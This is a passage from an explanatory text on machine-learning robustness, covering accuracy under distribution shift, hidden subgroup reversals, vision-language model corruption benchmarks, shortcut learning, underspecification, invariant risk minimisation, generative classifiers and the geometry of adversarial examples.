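If *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.4, a model with 90% accuracy in familiar conditions would have about 81% in the new ones, and a model with 99% would have about 97%. Both accuracies fall by the same amount on the stretched scale, but the better model loses about 2 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the other.

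The fit was often very close. *R*², which equals 1 if every point lies exactly on the line, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite pictures in WILDS. Training a model for longer, giving it more data of the same kind or changing its settings moved it along the line but not off it. This is much more regular than theory suggested, since Ben-David and colleagues' bound allows two equally accurate models to differ widely in accuracy after a shift.

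The best model on the old data is therefore usually the best on the new data too. The loss can still be large even when the line holds, and calculating *a* and *b* requires labels from the new conditions.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On the tissue slides in WILDS, models that were right 95% of the time at the familiar hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% at a new one. There were two possible answers, so 50% is no better than guessing, and a test at the familiar hospitals could not have distinguished the worst models from the best. For the wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a line fairly well (*R*² = 0.881), but those trained from scratch followed one less closely (*R*² = 0.536).

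Models that are more accurate in the original conditions can even do worse in new ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this.

### When the best model does worse on most patients

An overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on most cases falls. Suppose two models examine X-rays at a new hospital. Three quarters of the patients belong to one group, though nobody has identified it:

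| | Accuracy on the group (75% of patients) | Accuracy on the rest (25%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 98% | 77% |
| Model B | 74% | 70% | 73% |

Model A is better overall but worse for three patients in four.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in data where accuracy on the line seems to hold. They trained up to 4,200 models for each task and recorded which new examples each model got right. They then used their method, OODSelect, to search for a subset of a chosen size on which the models that are most accurate in familiar conditions tend to be least accurate.

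The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections of images and tested on detecting any abnormality in images from another hospital system. Across all 71,433 new images, accuracy on the old and new data had a correlation of 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, the correlation was −0.60. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

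The table gives the largest subset in each task with a clearly negative correlation, which Salaudeen and colleagues set at −0.3 or below.

| Task | New conditions | Share of new data in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities in chest X-rays | Another hospital system | 75% |
| Toxic comments | Other demographic groups | 50% |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital 5 | 40% |
| Common objects | Another photo collection | 30% |
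| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital 4 | 25% |
| Wildlife | Another camera location | 25% |
| Objects in different artistic styles | Sketches | 6% |

Searching through enough subsets could turn up a reversed relation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one set of models and measured the correlations on others. The reversal remained, though its strength changed, when the two sets of models had no network designs in common. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The search also found very little reversal among the sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to features that predict the label only in familiar conditions.

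*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from the researchers' department, MIT EECS, states the result more strongly than the paper does. It reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The paper's main evidence is a correlation across many models. A correlation of −0.60 means that better models tended to do worse on the subset, but it allows for exceptions, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its best model is the worst one for most of its new patients. It should measure accuracy on separate groups before relying on the average.

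Vision-language models that were not trained on these tasks did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the "familiar" and "new" pictures were both new to these models, unless the models had already seen both on the internet.

### Small changes that do a lot of damage

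*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested whether models make more mistakes the worse a picture looks. It covered 11 vision-language models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. The pictures were altered in 42 ways at three levels of severity, and in seven ways without severity levels, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 altered conditions.

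The models answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMBench, with 869 questions in this experiment, mostly tests visual perception. MMMU-Pro, with 532, requires more reasoning and specialist knowledge. The wording of the questions stayed the same, and each model also answered them without a picture. The main results are averages over nine models and exclude two that reason at length before answering, which Saxena and colleagues analysed separately.

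On MMBench, severe darkening, which leaves a tenth of the original brightness, lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average. Mild glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest losses came from severe upsampling, which enlarges the picture and fills in the missing pixels by interpolation. Every model lost at least 26 points, and one lost 33.9. Severe elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes parts of the picture, lowered accuracy by 23 to 29 points.

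The table shows the average loss for the three Qwen models in the main comparison, in percentage points.

| Alteration | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Shot noise (graininess) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Darkening | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The figure for severe darkening is higher here than the nine-model average of 1.6. Other results in the paper suggest that darkening affected the Qwen models less than most, so the average may be too low. But even a loss of 4 points is only half the loss from mild glass blur. Glass blur did less damage as it became more severe, and compression strong enough to leave visible blocks in a picture did almost no damage.

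How bad a picture looks is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses, at least when comparing different kinds of alteration. (Saxena and colleagues set the severity levels themselves and did not ask people to rate the pictures.) Within one kind of alteration, severity was a better guide. Its rank correlation with the loss of accuracy averaged 0.71 on MMBench, where 1 would mean that a more severe version always did more harm, but only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

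A small change can also have a large effect on an access list, since mistyping "Priya" as "Prya" locks her out. But an administrator can foresee that, whereas an engineer could not have predicted from a vision-language model's weights that frosted glass would reduce its accuracy more than near-darkness.

Most mild alterations did little harm. Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of them lowered the MMBench score by at most one point, or about nine questions. Across all pairs of model and alteration, 304 of 378 mild cases stayed within that limit, and only two lost more than ten points. Among the severe cases, 94 stayed within the limit and 38 lost more than ten points. Severe alterations are therefore more dangerous overall, but an owner can't ignore mild ones, because a few do serious harm.

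Some of the lost accuracy may not come from errors by the model. Turning pictures upside down lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.3 points, inverting their colours lowered it by 10.1 and mirroring them lowered it by 6.9. If a question asks what colour a car is or what stands to its left, these changes can alter the right answer, while the answer key stays the same. Glass blur and upsampling don't alter the right answer.

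A small loss can also be misleading. On MMMU-Pro, the worst alteration lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by only 7.4 points, and about three quarters of the alterations raised it slightly. But the score fell by just 7.1 points when Saxena and colleagues removed the picture entirely, so the model was barely using the picture and could hardly lose much when it was damaged. On MMBench, removing the picture lowered the nine models' scores by 46.7 points on average, and severe upsampling eliminated about two thirds of the benefit of having one.

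Neither size nor extra reasoning reliably prevented large losses. On MMBench, the Qwen models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights both failed severely in 3.8% of the altered conditions, while an InternVL model with 4 billion weights did so in 9.8%. The two models that reason at length still lost about 30 points under severe upsampling. All 11 models have publicly available weights, and none has more than 30 billion, so the experiment doesn't show how much the largest commercial models would lose.

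Saxena and colleagues suspect that the weakness arises because most of these models cut a picture into small square patches. Darkening changes all the patches in much the same way, whereas glass blur and distortion rearrange the details inside them. They did not test this explanation directly. They recommend training models on resampled, distorted and flipped pictures, but this training may have to cover many kinds of change. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier research which found that training a network on one type of blur did not adequately prepare it for others.

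## Why do networks rely on features that stop working?

Training lowers a classifier's average error on past examples, but that average doesn't show which features will keep predicting the right answer. Suppose the company trains a classifier on last year's requests, half of which should have been granted, using two yes-or-no features. The first, whether the user works on the project that the file belongs to, matches the right answer for 90% of requests every year. The second, whether the request came from an office network, matched the right answer for 95% of requests last year, because nearly everyone who needed the files worked in an office. Since then, most employees have started working from home and contractors have taken over their desks, so the second feature now matches the right answer for only 20% of requests.

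If the classifier can use only one feature, training selects the network, because its average error is 5%, compared with 10% for project membership. When that feature stops working, accuracy falls from 95% to 20%. It would have stayed at 90% with project membership.

Letting the classifier use both features doesn't help. The network feature is right with odds of 19 to 1 and project membership with odds of 9 to 1. If they make their mistakes independently, the network feature is right about twice as often when they disagree, so the best classifier for last year's data always follows it. A second lasting feature, also right 90% of the time, would reduce the loss of accuracy. The best classifier would then take a majority vote of the three features, and its accuracy would fall from 98% on last year's data to 85%. A classifier that ignored the network feature would be 90% accurate in both years.

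Collecting a million more requests from last year, or testing on requests held back from that year, would only confirm the 5% and the 10%. Engineers need information from outside the data, such as the company's plans for home working, to prefer project membership. An administrator can make the same mistake by writing "permit if the request comes from an office network", but she can read that condition in the rule and delete it when people start working from home.

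### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on data like the training data but fail under other conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three kinds of rule fit these pictures: rules based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance level when the shapes appeared in other places.

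The network's design affects which shortcuts it can learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have used location here. The usual training penalty also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, because confident, correct answers leave little penalty to reduce by learning anything else. For a request that should be granted, the penalty is 0.05 at a score of 0.95 and 0.01 at a score of 0.99.

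Some shortcuts are obvious to people, such as the grass behind the cows in most photographs, while others are fine pixel patterns that people barely notice. Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that navigated a maze by the smell of the paint on its walls, though they had seemed to be using the colour.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks could rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones predicted the label better, so lower average error doesn't explain every shortcut. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. One piece is enough if one class lies above zero and the other below, but it takes six if the classes alternate in seven bands.

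One experiment used a dataset that combined a simple feature, which could classify 95% of examples correctly, with several more complex seven-band features, each of which could classify all of them. Networks trained on the seven-band features alone reached 100% accuracy on new examples. When the simple feature was also present, networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95%.

Shah and colleagues also made images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard networks classified these images perfectly from the digit. Swapping the photographs at random didn't change their answers, though a network trained on the photographs alone was right 95.4% of the time. Neither combining several networks nor training them to resist deliberate changes to their inputs made them use the complex features.

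These datasets are artificial, partly because it is hard to define a "feature" in real pictures. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than most networks in use. The bias may also do harm without any obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can increase differences in accuracy between groups, even in balanced data, if one group is harder for the model to learn.

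### Underspecification

Training may also not favor one feature over the other. Suppose project membership had agreed with the right answer 95% of the time last year, as the network did. A classifier that used only project membership would then get the same test score as one that used only the network. Which classifier the company got could depend on the random initial weights.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source. Those models may behave very differently in use. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for *D* days. Early on, cases grow at a rate of

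β − 1/*D*.

If each infected person infects 0.3 others a day for 10 days, the growth rate is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if each infects 0.7 others a day for 2 days, so early case counts can't distinguish the two. But in the model, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures didn't predict its score on the pixelated ones. Two copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary pictures and on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, the collection of household objects in unusual positions.

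D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of one language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well, but they relied to different degrees on the same shortcut, which was to associate certain professions with women. The correlation between a version's associations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The office-network example can be altered to show how these explanations differ:

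| Accuracy of project membership in training | Accuracy of office network in training | What training picks | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | The network | Lower average error |
| 100%, but only through a complicated pattern | 95% | Possibly the network | Simplicity bias |
| 95% | 95% | Either one | Underspecification |

Shortcut learning can occur in every row, but the rows differ in how much accuracy a model loses on the old data without the shortcut. In the top row, the loss is 5 points, and every training run will tend to produce the same fault. In the bottom row, there is no loss, and different runs may produce different faults.

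### Chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. The network's AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

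A program that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861 on the pooled test. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner. Most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough on their own to identify its source.

The pneumonia network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so its result in Indiana was no worse than its results within the hospitals it had trained on. The pooled score made the network look better than it was, because recognizing the hospital raises the score only when a test mixes patients from different hospitals.

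Zech and colleagues confirmed this by choosing 10,000 patients from each source and varying only the pneumonia rates. With a rate of 5% at both, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are rough.)

Early COVID-19 detectors had an even stronger shortcut. Their developers often took all the X-rays of infected patients from one source and all the others from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who studied these systems, explained in an article by the University of Washington's computer science school that a system trained on such data can learn to recognize datasets instead of disease (Allen School, 2021).

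In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt networks that detect COVID-19 in X-rays and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks relied partly on the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, and on how patients held their shoulders. Swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays shifted the predictions accordingly, and by more than swapping random patches did. Detectors trained on X-rays from a single region of Spain also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

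More careful data collection may remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a popular open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

Testing at another hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patients' positions also existed in the outside data, so it could raise scores there too. They concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of the disease.

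Tests of language models have the same weakness. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues ranked question-answering models by their accuracy on five outside datasets and, separately, by how little they relied on known shortcuts. The rankings correlated at only 0.09 and 0.25 for two of the datasets, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary test on familiar data. This is partly because many of the outside datasets contain the same shortcuts as the training data.

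### Invariant risk minimisation

Engineers can sometimes detect a shortcut because its relationship with the right answer varies between sources of data. Suppose the office network predicted the right answer 99% of the time at one branch of the company and 91% at another, while project membership predicted it 90% of the time at both. A well-calibrated classifier based on the network should then be much more confident at the first branch, with a raw score for a grant of ln(99/1), or 4.6, compared with ln(91/9), or 2.3, at the second. A classifier based on project membership should have a score of ln(90/10), or 2.2, at both.

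Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a classifier that is the best possible one in every such "environment" at once. The practical version chooses the function *f* that produces the raw scores by minimising

Σₑ [*R*ₑ(*f*) + λ · (d*R*ₑ(*w*·*f*)/d*w* at *w* = 1)²].

Here *R*ₑ is the average penalty in environment *e*, and *w* multiplies all the raw scores, much as temperature scaling divides them. The derivative is zero if no small rescaling would improve the scores in that environment. A classifier based on project membership can make the derivative zero at both branches, but one based on the network can't, because it would need scores of 4.6 and 2.3 at the same time. λ determines how heavily such conflicts count. If the network had agreed 95% of the time at both branches, there would be no conflict, and IRM would not reject it.

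In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. For each type of text, they created a shortcut in three ways: the label produced the misleading feature, a hidden cause affected both, or the selection of examples linked them. The shortcut's correlation with the label was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and it was reversed in the final test.

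In these nine set-ups, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training on familiar data, but 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when the shortcut was inverted. The largest gain was in telling thrillers from romances, where inverting the shortcut reduced accuracy from 81.2% to 14.7% with ordinary training and from 79.0% to 72.8% with IRM.

Whether IRM is worth using depends on how likely the shortcut is to invert. If IRM lowers accuracy by *c* points when conditions stay the same and raises it by *g* points when the shortcut inverts, it improves expected accuracy when the probability of an inversion is above *c*/(*c* + *g*). This threshold is about 4% for the thrillers and romances and 36% in the least favourable set-up, which used news articles.

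IRM also helped with a naturally occurring shortcut, the association between gender and profession. When Grunenwald and colleagues predicted people's professions from their biographies with that association reversed, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. The benefit was smaller when they linked Morgan Freeman's name to favourable film reviews and Adam Sandler's to unfavourable ones. A moderate λ raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A λ ten times larger made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

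These experiments suited IRM fairly well because Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments to differ in the shortcut and trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model. Earlier results were less encouraging. Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for IRM on WILDS, their collection of realistic shifts. Dranker and colleagues found in 2021 that IRM helped little when the environments were natural categories of text, and more when they built the environments around a known bias. An owner who knows the shortcut well enough to do this could often remove it or rebalance the data instead.

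### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers estimate P(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier instead models what inputs with each label look like, P(*x* | *y*), and obtains the probability of the label from Bayes' rule:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*) / Σₖ P(*x* | *k*) P(*k*).

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers for images and text. The image classifier adds random noise to an image, tries to remove it once for each possible label, and picks the label that lets it remove the noise most accurately. The text classifier picks the label for which a language model assigns the text the highest probability.

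An ordinary classifier can stop learning once it can predict a picture's label from the background, but a generative classifier also has to model the object in the foreground. Measurements on online comments supported this explanation. Examples that fitted the shortcut soon had little effect on the ordinary classifier's weights, but they continued to affect the generative classifier's weights.

The table shows percent accuracy on familiar data and after a shift. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, "shifted" means the group of examples on which a method did worst. For the satellite images, it means the worst region in a later period. "Best special method" is the best of three methods that reweight or rebalance the training data.

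| Task | Familiar: ordinary | Familiar: generative | Shifted: ordinary | Shifted: best special method | Shifted: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tumours, new hospital) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
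| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did best after all five shifts, though on CelebA balancing the classes did almost as well. On CelebA and CivilComments, their accuracy on the shifted data was also higher than the usual linear relation with accuracy on familiar data would predict. On CivilComments, accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 8 points, but accuracy on familiar data fell by almost 11. Li and colleagues also say these classifiers, especially the image ones, take too much computation to be practical.

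A generative classifier wouldn't solve the office-network problem. Even a perfect model of last year's requests would assign odds of 19 to 1 to the network and 9 to 1 to project membership, so Bayes' rule would again give the network more weight. Li and colleagues found a similar limit in simulations with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. When the lasting feature was almost always right, a simple generative method put hardly any weight on the shortcut. When the lasting feature was noisier, and would be right about 95% of the time on its own, the generative method did worse than ordinary training both before and after the shift.

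### Plain training on more varied data

Special training methods often fail to beat ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared many of them under the same conditions and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any. In Li and colleagues' experiments on tumours from a new hospital, ordinary training scored 78.3%, while two methods designed to counter shortcuts scored about 66%.

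Ordinary training can drop a shortcut if the data contain enough cases where it fails. Suppose the company adds some of this year's requests, for which the office network is right only 20% of the time. If these make up a fraction *f* of the training data, the office network's average accuracy is 95% − 75% × *f*. Once *f* exceeds one fifteenth, this falls below the 90% accuracy of project membership, and training will select project membership, the lasting feature, instead.

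Varied training data also seem to explain much of the robustness of CLIP and similar models. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested several possible causes, including the amount of data, the captions and the training method, and found that the diversity of the training pictures was the main cause. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' observation that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset only gets bigger, since more pictures of cows on grass don't make grass a worse predictor of cows.

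But broader training doesn't remove underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network first trained on many more pictures. It scored 52% on ObjectNet, twice ResNet-50's score, but copies with different random seeds still varied more on ObjectNet and most of the altered pictures than on ordinary ones.

Adding sources can even create a shortcut. Zech and colleagues' network could use the difference in pneumonia rates only because its training data came from two hospitals. When they equalized the rates, the data still came from both hospitals, but knowing the hospital no longer helped the network predict pneumonia. The company would have to take similar care when adding requests from people who work from home, because if all of those requests should be granted, the classifier could learn to admit anyone who connects from outside the office.

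## Why can a tiny deliberate change flip a decision?

A small change can properly alter a decision if it also changes the right answer. Under a rule that requires three months' service, one more day can turn a refusal into a grant, as the rule's author intended. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier's decision changes even though the right answer stays the same. For instance, a classifier that correctly labelled a photograph of a dog may return "ostrich" after someone alters the photograph too slightly for people to notice.

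Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, date research on deliberate attacks against machine learning back to 2004. Tiny changes to pictures became a subject of their own after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, managed to fool every network they studied on every picture they tried. For a picture *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the network *f* return that label:

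minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*.

Here ‖*r*‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The changes that made the network AlexNet label various pictures as ostriches averaged about 0.0065 per pixel value. Digital pictures usually store brightness in 255 steps, so this is less than two steps.

Random noise did much less harm than deliberate changes. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the pictures hardly readable, yet a network still got 51% right. Deliberate changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

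Szegedy and colleagues also found that the changes often transfer between networks. Pictures altered to fool one digit classifier fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise never did. An attacker may therefore be able to craft the changes on a similar network, without the target network's weights.

### Many small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed the complicated, nonlinear shape of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Their argument starts with a classifier that multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results:

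*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. To raise *z* as much as possible, she adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every one of the *n* changes then pushes the score up, and the total increase is

ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = ε*mn*,

where *m* is the average size of a weight.

A typical ImageNet classifier takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. If the weights have a size of 0.01 and each value changes by one brightness step, 1/255, in the direction that raises the score *z*, then *z* rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. This is enough to take *z* from −3 to 2.9, and the estimated probability from 5% to 95%.

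If the attacker chose the signs at random instead, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical effect would be ε*m*√*n*, or about 0.015, and the probability would move by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Both changes alter every pixel value by the same amount, but the aligned one has 388 (√*n*) times the effect.

The small payroll classifier has only two features, so this ratio is 1.4, and nobody can get in by making changes too small to notice. An access list doesn't add anything up, so a nearly correct name doesn't count as a partial match.

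Deep networks aren't linear, but their gradient, which measures how the penalty responds to a small change in each pixel value, can take the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" changes every value by ε in the direction that increases the penalty *J* for the right answer:

*η* = ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*).

Finding such a change takes a single gradient calculation. On handwritten digits, a change of size ε = 0.25 is visible but leaves the digits easy to read. With this change, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

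The success of such a crude method is evidence for the linear explanation, but a later test contradicts its strict form. A network of ReLU units is exactly linear only within each of its regions, so if the strict form were true, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they don't, and that the path from one to the other crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. A weaker form could still be true, because a score can keep rising across many regions with different slopes.

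*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. These networks haven't been trained, so their adversarial examples can't come from flawed training data or a mistake in training.

### Errors close to almost every picture

Ford and colleagues started from a less surprising weakness, which is that networks make mistakes on pictures with random noise. Suppose we add noise with standard deviation σ to every value in a picture, and a fraction μ of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side of the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, only the noise perpendicular to it matters, and that part follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. The distance from the original picture to the boundary must then be

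−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The noise has a length of about σ√*n*, or 39, because all 150,528 values contribute to it. Random changes of that length cause an error only once in 100 tries, yet an error exists about 170 times closer to the original picture, at a distance of 0.23. A change of that size spread evenly over the picture would alter each value by less than a sixth of a brightness step.

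Real decision boundaries are not flat, but a theorem about the normal distribution covers every shape. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong (and μ is below one half), the median distance from a *noisy* copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Among boundaries with the same error rate, a flat one keeps errors farthest from the typical noisy picture. Making errors rarer helps little. Cutting the error rate from one noisy copy in 100 to one in a million would only double the limit, to 0.48.

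In Ford and colleagues' tests, five networks came close to this limit. The theorem doesn't cover clean pictures, but most clean pictures also had errors at roughly the distance a flat boundary would give. For one ImageNet picture, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The flat-boundary formula put the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the formula gives only the rough scale of the distance.

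### No errors in 20 million tests

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem, often called "adversarial spheres", in which the right answer is always known. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network classifies which sphere the point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes when tested on 20 million more.

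That result puts its error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million, by the rule of three. Even so, an attack confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. An attacker could therefore turn almost any correct answer into a wrong one with a fairly short move, and the altered input would still be a valid point on the sphere.

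A simpler network, designed for this problem, shows how such errors can stay hidden. Its boundary is an ellipsoid whose shape depends on 500 numbers, and it classifies perfectly if all of them fall within a certain range. Trained on unlimited data, the network became perfect and so had no adversarial examples. Trained on a million examples, it got most of the 500 numbers wrong, but for a typical point these errors cancelled out, and the network again made no mistakes in 20 million tests. An attacker can search for the rare points where the errors don't cancel.

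Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average penalty fell, but the worst-case penalty rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Ordinary training minimizes only the average penalty, so it can make a perfect boundary imperfect if doing so increases the network's confidence on typical points.

### Real pictures occupy very little space

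Unlike points on a sphere or copies with random noise, photographs don't spread evenly over the space available to them, because most possible combinations of pixel values look like static. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for theorems stating that adversarial examples are inevitable. They fitted a box around all the pictures of each class in three collections. If the space of all possible pictures has a volume of 1, a typical box for pictures of vegetable seeds with 32 by 32 pixels had a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. The boxes were even smaller at higher resolutions.

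One well-known theorem gives a minimum probability that a picture has an adversarial example close by, but it assumes that no class is packed too densely into a small part of the space. With the measured volumes, that minimum falls below zero, which leaves open the possibility of a robust classifier for these pictures.

In practice, however, attacks became easier as the resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked many networks, including some with defences, using the same pictures at four resolutions. For one classifier built on CLIP, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the original pictures was a tenth as large at 400 by 400 pixels as at 64 by 64. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

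Their objection doesn't affect Ford and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem concerns noisy copies and the noise does fill the space evenly. But it does mean that extending the theorem to clean photographs requires further assumptions.

### How large a region counts as "cat"

A newer geometric account concerns the classifier's own regions rather than the pictures. These regions resemble the acceptance regions of the biometric matchers. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They used CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of small pictures with 3,072 pixel values each.

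To sample the region for "cat", they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident that it was a cat. They then measured in how many directions the samples varied. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, the effective number of dimensions is

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

which is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction. Real pictures of one class scored about 10. The samples from an ordinary network scored about 3,060, and to a person they looked like noise.

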